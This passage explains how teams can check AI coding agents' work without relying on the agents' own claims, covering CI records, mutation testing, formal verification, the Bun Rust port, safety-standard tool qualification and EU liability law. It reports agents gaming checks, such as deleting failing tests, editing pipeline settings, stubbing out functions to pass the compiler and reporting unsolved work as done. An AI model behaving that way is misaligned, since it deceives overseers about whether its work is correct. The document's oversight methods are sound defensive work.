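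A team can still use an incident to decide on a control without knowing how often such incidents happen. Suppose its agents request five deletions of live data a week, and approving each one takes ten minutes. Over 50 working weeks, the approvals take about 42 hours. If an accidental deletion would lose the team 500 hours of work and approval would reliably prevent it, the control saves time overall if it prevents more than one such accident every 12 years. The team needs only a rough judgment about whether its own accidents would be that frequent. It would need actual rates to decide whether agents are more dangerous than engineers running the same commands, and settling Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times would also require them.

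## Ways to check agent-written code independently of the agent

Narrow permissions and separate backups limit the damage from a false claim, but a team needs independent checks to find out which claims are false. An independent check doesn't rely on the agent's account and is unlikely to share the agent's error. Many checks meet only the first condition. If an agent misunderstands a request and writes a test based on the same misunderstanding, the test will pass even when the team runs it on a separate machine.

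### Reading the result from continuous integration

A team can start by checking the test results in continuous integration instead of relying on the agent's report. The pipeline fetches one exact version of the code onto a clean machine, runs a fixed list of commands and records whether each one succeeded. This settles whether all tests pass for that version. It also exposes code that works only where the agent wrote it, for instance because the agent installed a package there without adding it to the project's dependency list.

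An agent's decision to submit its work is poor evidence that the work is correct. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external test.

Jarmak separates two questions about any such test: whether it ran properly on the intended code, and whether it can tell acceptable behavior from unacceptable behavior. Continuous integration mostly addresses the first, but an agent that can edit the tests or the pipeline's settings can make even that result unreliable, for example by deleting a failing test so that the run passes. A team can require a person's approval for changes to those files and compare the number of tests that ran with the previous day's number. If the shop's project had 412 tests yesterday and only 409 ran today, somebody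 should find out why the other three did not run.

A failed check also has to block the merge. Some pipelines record a failure but still let anyone merge the change. Jarmak recommends testing the merge gate itself, which a team can do by submitting a change that ought to fail and confirming that the system refuses to merge it.

### Tests that the agent did not write

A test from another source can catch a misunderstanding that the agent's own tests repeat. For the shop's double charges, a tester could write a test from the customer's complaint without looking at the agent's patch. The test might interrupt a payment after the card company has accepted it, then count the charges. Like the tests SWE-bench uses to check a repair, it should fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

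Existing tests take less work because somebody has already written them, but they check that old behavior still works. An agent that changes nothing will usually pass them all. One of the failed repairs in the trial by Jiang and colleagues also passed all the existing tests. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found that outside tests can be wrong too.

Some tests don't need anyone to work out the right answer in advance. For example, a shop could replay last month's orders through the old and new versions of its software on a test system and list every order where the totals differ, so that a person has to examine only those orders. Fuzzing runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, which are faults whatever the correct output is. Neither method would detect a wrong price that both versions charge.

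### Inserting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects mistakes in code. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. The change counts as detected if at least one test fails. The tool repeats this for hundreds of changes and reports the share detected.

Suppose the shop's new code charges a card if the order is unpaid and there have been fewer than three attempts. The agent has written two tests, both with no earlier attempts. One uses an unpaid order and expects a charge, and the other uses a paid order and expects no charge.

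| Inserted fault | Test with unpaid order | Test with paid order | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never charge the card | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Ignore whether the order is paid | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Charge if either condition holds | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Allow one attempt too many | Passes | Passes | No |
| Ignore the number of attempts | Passes | Passes | No |

The tests detect three of the five faults, a score of 60%, even though together they run every line of the code. A third test, with an unpaid order and three earlier attempts, would detect the other two.

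Mutation testing is a good way to judge tests that an agent wrote because the tool inserts the faults mechanically, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's claims. A high score shows that the tests detect changes in the code, but not that the code does what the developer wanted. If the shop's limit should have been one attempt instead of three, the tests could score 100% while enforcing the wrong limit.

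Some inserted changes don't affect how the program behaves, so no test can detect them, and a person may have to identify them. The method also takes a lot of computing time. Running a two-minute test suite once for each of a thousand inserted faults takes about 33 hours on one machine, which is a reason to insert faults only in the lines the agent changed.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. A type checker, for example, confirms that a function expecting a number never receives text, and a security scanner can check whether user input could reach a database command. Because static analysis doesn't depend on trying particular inputs, it can find a fault in a branch that no test reaches.

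Static analysis suits claims about the structure of the code, such as the agent's claim that the shop's old retry function is unused. But it can miss calls when a program builds a function's name while running, perhaps by joining "retry_" to the type of card. A search for the full name will then find no caller, even though the program calls the function every day. A tool can report every possible problem to avoid such misses, but developers then have to work through more false alarms.

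Static analysis tools apply rules that engineers wrote before the agent wrote the code, so they are less likely than a second language model to repeat the agent's mistake. But most tools let programmers, and therefore agents, switch off a warning with a comment in the code, so the team should count those comments along with the warnings. Static analysis also has no information about the program's purpose, so it can miss a bug that is valid code, such as charging a card twice.

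### Review by another model

Teams can also ask a second model to look for faults. This is attractive because most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues think line-by-line human review can't keep up. The second model usually works in a fresh conversation and sees the changed lines, sometimes with the original request. Unlike a static analyzer, it can detect when the code does something other than what was requested.

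An objection from such a reviewer is more useful than an approval because a developer can test it. If the reviewer reports that a lost connection causes a second charge, the developer can write a test that drops the connection and check for a second charge. An approval is one more unverified claim, and the model reviewers in the *BOBA* experiment did little better than guessing.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. That comparison will reveal inconsistencies, but it will miss a consistent program that does the wrong task. A reviewer with the session log can use it to check the agent's report, as FaithDetector does.

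A high agreement rate between two reviewers can also be misleading. Two reviewers that approve everything always agree, but they catch no errors. Jarmak gives an example in which two reviewers both approve 85 of 100 items, both reject five, and disagree about ten. They agree 90% of the time, but since each approves 90% of the items, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

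A team therefore has to test its reviewers on changes whose faults it already knows. An ordinary sample contains too few faulty changes for this. If only two of 100 are faulty, missing one lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. Jarmak suggests including far more faulty items than occur naturally, then reweighting the results to match normal work.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

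Tests can't cover every possible input to most programs, but formal verification can. Somebody writes a specification, which states in a logical language what the program must do. A person or model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, examines every step. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter if an agent wrote the proof. But the team has to make sure that the proof is complete. Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets authors leave a gap with the word "sorry", and the verification language Dafny lets them assume a fact without proving it.

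In 2025, models' success at writing proved programs varied widely between languages. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% of those in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% of those in Lean. The researchers also reported that the best success rate on an easier task, verifying existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Given that pace, the 2025 figures probably understate what current models can do, though success on short benchmark problems doesn't show that a model could verify a whole payment system.

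A valid proof does not prove the agent's claim if the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for the shop says that after a successful payment, the card company's records contain a charge for the price of the order. A program that charges the customer twice satisfies this specification, because it does not require exactly one charge. The specification also needs correct assumptions about the outside world. If it assumes that the card company always replies, the proof does not cover payments whose reply gets lost, and those lost replies may be causing the double charges.

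Models make mistakes in specifications too. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues had models write code, specifications and proofs in Lean. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and adequate specifications for 51.0%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs. If an agent writes both the program and the specification, a person who understands the request still has to read the specification. This is more practical than reading all the code because the specification is often shorter.

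### When two checks make the same mistake

Combining checks helps most when they miss different faults. If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%. In general, the share that both miss is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the faults the first missed.

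In the earlier example, 2% of an agent's reports were false. Two independent checks would reduce that to about 0.02%, while two checks with identical blind spots would reduce it only to about 0.2%. For reports whose failure would waste 280 hours, a 15-minute check could be skipped only if no more than about 0.1% of reports were false. The independent pair would meet that limit and the other pair would not, even though each check looks equally good on its own.

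In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without working together. The versions were individually quite reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult calculations. Having separate authors did not make the failures independent, because all the programmers faced the same hard problem.

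Language models may have even more in common than those students, since many learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often with more accurate models, and with models that shared a developer or architecture. A reviewer from another company should therefore help somewhat. A more accurate reviewer could share more of the coding model's wrong answers, but it would also make fewer errors, so the pair might still miss less.

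*The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a coder and a reviewer from one model family as "two samples from the same prior" and argues that their joint miss rate approaches the miss rate of one alone. This is a theoretical argument about a limiting case, so it doesn't show how much their misses overlap in real code reviews.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model write the same requirement in two formal languages, chosen to make identical mistakes less likely, and compares the resulting specifications. The table shows how often two wrong specifications had the same meaning, averaged over three model settings.

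| Programming problems | Both in the same language | One in each language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.23% | 21.88% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.07% | 5.72% |

Changing the language reduced shared errors on both sets of problems, but most of those on HumanEval+ remained. The percentages apply only when both specifications are wrong, so how often a team would accept a wrong one also depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose each specification is wrong for 20% of tasks, and two wrong ones match a quarter of the time. If the errors are independent, both specifications are wrong for 4% of tasks and match for 1%. If the errors always occur on the same tasks, both are wrong for 20% and match for 5%.

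A team can measure the overlap between two of its checks by inserting faults and counting how many get past both. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 200 inserted faults and their misses are independent, about two faults (1%) should get past both. If 12 (6%) do, a different kind of check, such as a test on the running system, would be a better second check.

### The port of Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code and installs packages, into Rust in May 2026, with strong independent tests to check the result. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner has an interest in the project looking successful because he created Bun, works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

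Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, the language of the rewrite, rejects many of the errors that cause these problems. The rewrite began on May 3, and Sumner merged it on May 14, adding just over a million lines. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

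The tests were unusually well suited to checking the port because they existed before it and were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, and he confirmed by hand that they were running.

The checks caught different problems at different stages:

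- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents got rid of them by replacing the faulty functions with stubs, empty stand-ins that compile but don't do the work. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed long justifications.
- At least two copies of the model reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One found code that freed a block of memory while another library was still using it. The code had compiled without complaint.
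- The first full runs in continuous integration left 972 test files failing. Two days later 23 were failing, and on May 14 a single version passed on all six platforms. Some platforms had passed earlier and then failed again after further changes.

By the time of the merge, the Rust version matched the expected behavior in every case the tests covered, but it could still have differed from the old version elsewhere. In July, Sumner counted 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed, where the port had broken something that used to work.

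Most of these came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an agent copied an assertion (a line that checks an assumption) that contained a function call. Zig ran the call in every version of the program, but Rust removes the type of assertion the agent chose from release versions, along with any call inside it. As a result, the feature worked in debug versions but broke in the release versions, which users run.

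Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. It lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old error that the agents had faithfully translated from the Zig code. A test suite can easily miss both kinds of fault, because few tests use a project that large and a faithful copy of an old error matches the old behavior.

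Evidence from outside the company is more limited but favorable. Prisma, which hosts programs that run on Bun, describes a memory leak test in which memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the last Zig release, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Because both versions ran the same script, the comparison is strong evidence that this particular leak was gone.

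The port didn't remove every memory risk. Rust code marked "unsafe" can perform operations whose safety the compiler can't confirm. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), a page labeled as AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after the merge. It also found functions that Rust treated as safe but that other code could use to corrupt memory. Bun now runs a checking tool called Miri on part of the code. According to Rust's documentation, a clean result from Miri covers only the runs it observed and can't establish that the code is sound.

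Bun released its first stable Rust version, 1.4.0, on August 20 (Bun, 2026). The release notes for version 1.4.1, published two weeks later, list at least 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0 (Bun, 2026). One regression made network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. But 1.4.0 also contained many new features, and the notes don't identify which regressions came from the port. Ordinary development causes regressions too. According to Bun, version 1.4.2 fixed two that 1.4.1 had introduced. To tell whether the port made Bun less reliable, somebody would need to compare the number of regressions in 1.4.0 with the numbers for earlier releases of similar size.

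The agents started with advantages that few tasks offer: a working program to copy and tens of thousands of tests that defined success. A developer who asks for a new feature has neither, and somebody has to decide what the feature should do before any test can check it.

### Turning "tests pass" into a record

The statement "all tests pass" doesn't specify which tests ran, on what code or where. A team can require a record of these details so that another person could repeat the check.

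| Part of the record | Example for the shop's fix | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The full test command, with no filter | The agent ran only some of the tests |
| Code version | Commit 4f2a9c1, with no unsaved edits | The tests ran on older code |
| Environment | Pipeline run 8841, Linux, an empty test database | The code works on only one machine |
| Result | 413 tests ran, 413 passed, none skipped, with a link to the full output | The summary left out a failure |

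Jarmak would also include the versions of the tests and pipeline settings in the record, since the same code can pass one version of a test and fail another. The pipeline should produce the record automatically. If the agent writes it from memory, the commit and the numbers may be wrong, although a reviewer can discover this by rerunning the command.

Bun's audit links its count of 13,365 unsafe blocks to one search command and one commit, so anyone with the code can repeat the count without trusting the AI system that wrote the audit. The audit also estimates that about 9,300 of the blocks could become safe code. Repeating the search can't confirm that number, because it depends on judgments about what each block does.

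Outsiders can sometimes find evidence for a claim that was made without any. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer for Bun's version number and published the command he used. It returned 1.4.0 when the latest public release was 1.3.14, which supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping an unreleased version.

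A test record goes out of date when the code changes, so the tests need to run again after every edit. The record also has to match the claim. A run of 413 passing tests doesn't support "customers are no longer charged twice" unless one of those tests interrupts a payment. For that claim, the record should name the test and show that it failed on the old version and passed on the new one.

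## What safety standards and the law ask of development tools

Industries in which faulty software can kill people have rules for deciding which checks a team can leave entirely to software. The rules predate coding agents and deal mainly with compilers, code generators and test tools. Most teams, including the online shop's, do not have to follow them, but the reasoning behind them is useful to anyone deciding how far to rely on an agent.

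### Qualification makes up for a missing check

Safety standards use tool qualification to establish that engineers may trust a tool without checking its output. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 describes how to qualify tools. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires. This explanatory paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards.

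Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how engineers use it, not on how complicated it is. A compiler translates every line of an aircraft's software, so a fault in it could affect any part of the program. Yet aerospace teams typically leave their compilers unqualified because they test the compiled program.

Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, provided that they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. A tool's qualification applies only to one particular airborne system. A vendor can sell a package of supporting documents, but each customer has to show that the package fits its own project, so no vendor could sell a coding agent that is qualified for every customer.

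### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C has three criteria for deciding how much evidence a tool needs. The *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells test tools, describes them and the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
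| 2: the tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Level A covers software whose failure could cause a crash, and level D covers software whose failure would have only minor effects. A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, while a tool at TQL-5 must meet 14 and needs no evidence of how its developers built it.

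Suppose an agent writes a function for a level A flight computer. Engineers review the function against its requirement and test it as thoroughly as they would a colleague's code. The agent could introduce an error, but it needs no qualification because the team verifies what it wrote.

Now suppose an engineer writes the function, and an agent reports that it follows the project's coding rules. If the team accepts this report instead of checking the code against the rules itself, the agent needs qualification at TQL-5. If the team also cancels some tests because of the report, the agent needs TQL-4. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several verification filters in a row, and that using one tool's result to justify dropping other work removes a filter.

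The agent that gives a verdict never changes the software, but it needs more evidence than the agent that writes code, because the code is checked and the verdict is not. If nobody checks the code, the agent that writes it needs more evidence. For example, an agent that writes level A code from a diagram would need TQL-1 if nobody reviewed the code against that diagram. The requirement is stricter because this agent can put a new fault into the aircraft, whereas a checking tool can only miss a fault that somebody else introduced and that a later check might still find.

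*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that generating code with foundation models would require the strictest category of qualification because the code might contain bugs. Under DO-178C, that category applies only if the code goes into the most critical software and the team relies on it without verifying it.

A coding agent often writes code and then reports that it works. The same misunderstanding can cause a fault and hide it. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do much of the verification, so an agent's approval of its own code would not be enough.

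### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses two judgments about a tool to determine how much confidence in it is required, called the tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact (TI) is whether a malfunction in the tool could affect safety. Tool error detection (TD) is how confident the team is that it would prevent or detect the resulting error (Analog Devices, *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*). The levels in this table come from itemis' *Tool Qualification*.

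| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that the team would catch the error | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Not relevant | TCL1 | No qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1 | No qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | Low (TD3) | TCL3 | The most rigorous qualification |

An agent falls under TCL1 if the team fully verifies its code, because the team can then be highly confident of catching its errors. If the agent's verdict replaces a test, it falls under TCL2 when later tests in the vehicle would probably reveal a mistake, and TCL3 when nothing later would.

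Unlike DO-178C, ISO 26262 puts tools that introduce errors and tools that fail to detect them in the same impact class, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes. It therefore doesn't treat writing code as inherently riskier than checking it, and an agent whose code nobody checked would also fall under TCL3.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers corrected only 39% of the silent faults in an agent's work. A team that claims high confidence solely because an engineer reads everything the agent writes would therefore need evidence that its own reviewers do far better. It could get that evidence by inserting known faults and counting how many the reviewers correct.

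For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, itemis lists four methods of qualification. Each is harder to apply to a coding agent than to a compiler:

- Confidence from use requires a documented history of relevant operation. A history with last year's model, or with easier tasks, says little about the current agent.
- Evaluation of the development process would require the model's provider to show how it trained and tested the model.
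- Validation tests the tool against the requirements of one use. A team can do this without the provider's help, so it is probably the most practical method for an agent.
- Development according to a safety standard would have to begin before the tool exists, which rules it out for a general-purpose model that a provider has already trained.

For the functions whose failure would be most dangerous, the standard favors two methods, validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard, over the other two. A long record of satisfied users therefore carries the least weight as evidence for those functions.

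### Industrial systems: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. According to MathWorks, which sells engineering software, the first edition recommended certified tools for the lowest of the standard's four safety levels and highly recommended them for the other three. The 2010 edition also sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running program. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program.

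T2 and T3 tools need documentation that clearly defines their behavior, and the team has to assess how much it relies on them and how they could fail. For T3 tools, the team also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation. Without that evidence, the team needs effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults might cause.

A tool's class depends on what it produces, so an agent that writes code is T3 even if the team verifies every line. The team could still present that verification as one of its measures against the agent's faults. The table compares three uses of an agent under the three standards.

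| Use of the agent | DO-178C, level A | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes code that the team fully verifies | No qualification | TCL1 | T3 |
| Its verdict replaces a review or test | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team drops other work too | TCL3 if nothing else would catch a mistake | T2 |
| It writes code that nobody verifies | TQL-1 | TCL3 | T3 |

### What stands in the way of qualifying a language model

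Engineers can qualify a tool only if they have stated what it is supposed to do. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a conventional program that searches code for errors, qualifying that program under DO-330 would require a document stating what the program should do and the limits of what it covers, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and a way to ensure that developers use the qualified version.

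The limits of a language model's coverage are hard to document. The developers of a conventional checker can list the kinds of error it looks for. A model reviewing payment code may find a double charge in one file and miss the same fault in another because a variable has a different name, and no document describes in advance where it will miss the fault.

How hard it is to qualify an agent depends on the tool qualification level (TQL). Pothon notes that the users' requirements only have to cover the functions those users need. For an agent at TQL-5, that could be one sentence, such as "report every function that can charge a card twice", and the team could test the agent against it as a black box. From TQL-4 upward, the requirements must describe everything the tool can do, which seems infeasible for a general-purpose model.

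Varying output makes test results harder to interpret. A conventional checker that finds a fault once will find it again in the same file. If an agent finds a particular fault in 95% of runs, it will usually pass a test that runs it once, but in use it will miss the fault one time in 20. The team could run it three times and investigate any warning, which would raise detection to 99.99% if the misses were independent. But if each run also had a 5% chance of a false alarm on correct code, the chance of at least one false alarm in three runs would be 14%. Repeated runs also don't help with a fault that the model misses every time.

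Updates are a third obstacle. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team can reuse a qualification under DO-330 without repeating any of it only if the qualification level, supporting documents, environment, users' requirements and tool version are all unchanged. If the tool has changed, the team must analyze the effects, renew any evidence the change undermined, and show that the rest still holds. A small update to a model can change its response to any input, so it is hard to show that any earlier evidence still holds.

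Tools that don't use AI have this problem too. *ESBMC* describes an acute tension between the tool's frequent releases and DO-330, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. A coding agent adds to the problem because the customer may not control when the model changes.

### Freezing, restricting or verifying

A team can avoid some of the updates by freezing the version. The most reliable way is to keep a copy of the model's files and run it on the team's own computers, with a fixed harness and fixed instructions. A provider may also offer a dated version of a hosted model, but the provider decides when to withdraw it. A team that freezes the version keeps the old model's faults while others move to a better one. Freezing also doesn't supply the missing specification or make the output consistent.

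A team could shorten the specification by restricting the agent's use. For example, it could qualify the agent to check one coding rule, in one language, in files below a certain length, rather than to "review code". Pothon describes a similar fallback for conventional tools. A team that lacks the evidence for TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it can then take credit only for the check the tool performs and must keep the other work it had hoped to drop. However, a very narrow rule may not need a language model, because an ordinary static analysis tool could check it more predictably.

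The remaining option is to leave the agent unqualified and verify everything it produces, as aerospace teams do with compilers. This avoids the obstacles to qualifying a model, because the evidence concerns the code, not the agent. A team can use a qualified tool for part of the verification, and DO-330 includes guidance on using one to check an unqualified tool's output. But verification takes as much work as before, so writing code ten times faster speeds up delivery by less than that.

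EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, supports the same division in a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It proposes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If an organization relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper concerns AI-based tools in general, doesn't mention coding agents and is not a binding rule.

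More specific guidance is in preparation. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. They also list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI that is planned for publication at the end of 2026.

### Two attempts in safety-critical software

Recent projects have mostly chosen to verify the output. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) tested this approach on control software for a ground robot, a safety governor and a chemical detector. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the programs in Java. Conventional software then extracted a model of each program's behavior and passed it to three formal verification tools, which check for different kinds of fault.

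| What the language model received | Runs | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| The task only, with one attempt | 30 | 0 |
| Results of compilation and other early checks, with further attempts | 15 | 0 |
| The same results plus the verifiers' findings, with further attempts | 15 | 15 |

Eleven of the 30 single attempts didn't compile. With the verifiers' findings, every run succeeded within three attempts. In the 15 runs without those findings, the code passed all the earlier checks but failed at least one verifier, so a team that stopped at the earlier checks would have accepted faulty code in all 15.

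The researchers also found that a verifier can pass a program without proving anything useful about it. An early version of their software sometimes gave the verifiers the condition "true", which no program can violate. They changed the software and added an audit for such empty conditions.

The step that turns Java into a model is the weakest part of the process. If it leaves out a branch of the program, the verifiers will prove something about a different program from the one the team ships. The researchers have not shown that the step preserves the program's meaning, and nobody has qualified it. They therefore describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review before relying on it. The three programs also came from the same family of robotics software, for which the researchers had tuned their tools.

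*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO built for developing car software. It has separate tools for writing, editing and checking code, and developers can run the checking tool themselves on any code. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check", but most agents decide on their own when to check something.

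Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks on real projects. They reported using the checking tool more than its other two tools, including on code they had written themselves. This suggests that developers want such a tool, but the pilot was too small and short to show whether it reduced faults.

The checking tool also searches only for text patterns, so it can't follow a value from one function to another, and the researchers say production use still requires established analysis tools. On C code, the models' output scored better than AUMOVIO's own shipped code. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to what the checks measure rather than to better quality. The models had received the same rules in their prompts, so a good score partly reflects their following those rules. The developer decides when the check runs, which makes it independent of the agent's choices, but any gap in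 the rules can affect both the check and the code it examines.

### An assurance case for one merge

Safety engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and link each one to evidence. A useful case also lists the doubts that would defeat each claim, because people who want to release something tend to look for evidence in its favor.

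For the shop, the main claim might be: "Commit 4f2a9c1, an agent's fix for the double charges, may be merged into the payment service."

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The change stops the double charges | A tester's test, written from the complaint, fails on the old code and passes on the new | Some customers were charged twice for another reason, such as pressing the button twice |
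| It breaks nothing else | All 412 earlier tests pass, and last month's orders produce the same totals | Last month had no orders of an affected kind, such as part-refunds |
| The results belong to this commit | The pipeline's own record names the commit, the commands and the number of tests | The agent edited the tests or the pipeline's settings |
| It adds no unsafe code | A security scan, and a person's check of the new package and its publisher | The agent switched off a warning, or the package has the right name but a new owner |
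| The shop can limit the damage if the fix is wrong | A separate rule blocks a second charge for one order, and staff have practiced restoring the old version | Nobody has tested the rule since the last change to order numbers |

The agent's work report doesn't appear as evidence for any of these claims. A reviewer can still use it to decide where to look, and if the agent reports that something doesn't work, that is a good reason to stop.

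The reviewer has to deal with each doubt by finding more evidence, narrowing the claim or accepting the risk openly. Here, the reviewer might find in the payment records that 37 of the 40 double charges followed a lost connection and three followed a second press of the button. The first claim would then be false as written. The team could narrow it to "the change stops double charges after a lost connection", merge the fix and keep the complaint open for the other three customers.

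Some doubts affect more than one claim. If the agent changed the pipeline's settings, the reviewer can no longer rely on the test record, so the evidence for the first two claims fails as well. It therefore makes sense to check for such changes first, which only requires looking at the list of changed files.

Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If each of the five claims has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. In an earlier example, a team could skip a further 15-minute check only if the error rate was below 0.1%. With five claims, meeting that limit could mean keeping the doubt about each to 0.02%. Nobody can judge such a small doubt from a table, so the case is more useful as a list of what to check than as a way to calculate a probability.

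Pan and colleagues recommend a similar written argument for AI systems, with a list of events that require fresh evidence, such as a change of model or tools. Most of those events don't affect the case for this one commit, because its evidence is about the code. That evidence remains valid even if the provider replaces the model, as long as the commit and the service around it stay the same. A broader claim, such as "this agent's payment fixes may be merged without review", would depend on the agent's reliability, so the team would have to renew its evidence after every update.

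### Who answers for shipped code in the European Union

Two European laws place responsibility for software mainly on its manufacturer. Both count a company as the manufacturer if it has somebody else develop a product and sells it under its own name. Only a person or an organization can be a manufacturer, so a company answers for code that an agent wrote just as it does for code from an employee or contractor. Neither law requires the company to qualify its coding tools.

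| Law | Key dates | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 | The security of connected hardware and software sold in the EU |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) | National laws due by December 9, 2026; covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date | Compensation for people harmed by defective products |

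Under the text that the EU adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are already in force, and they also cover products that were on sale before the act's main duties begin. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The final report has to describe the fix, so a company that relied on an agent's false claim to have released one could misinform the authorities as well as its customers.

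From December 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of a new product and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also test its security regularly and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. They must take care that components from other sources, including open-source packages, don't make the product insecure. If a company's agent made up a package name and installed a malicious package registered under it, the company couldn't excuse itself by saying the agent chose the package. The most serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

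The act covers products, so it generally does not apply to an ordinary shop website. If the shop also offers customers a phone app, the app is a product, and so is any remote service that the shop provides and the app needs in order to work.

The revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Liability doesn't depend on negligence. Suppose an agent writes an update for a home heating controller, the update disables a safety limit, and the resulting fire damages a customer's house. The customer has to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the agent had reported a successful test.

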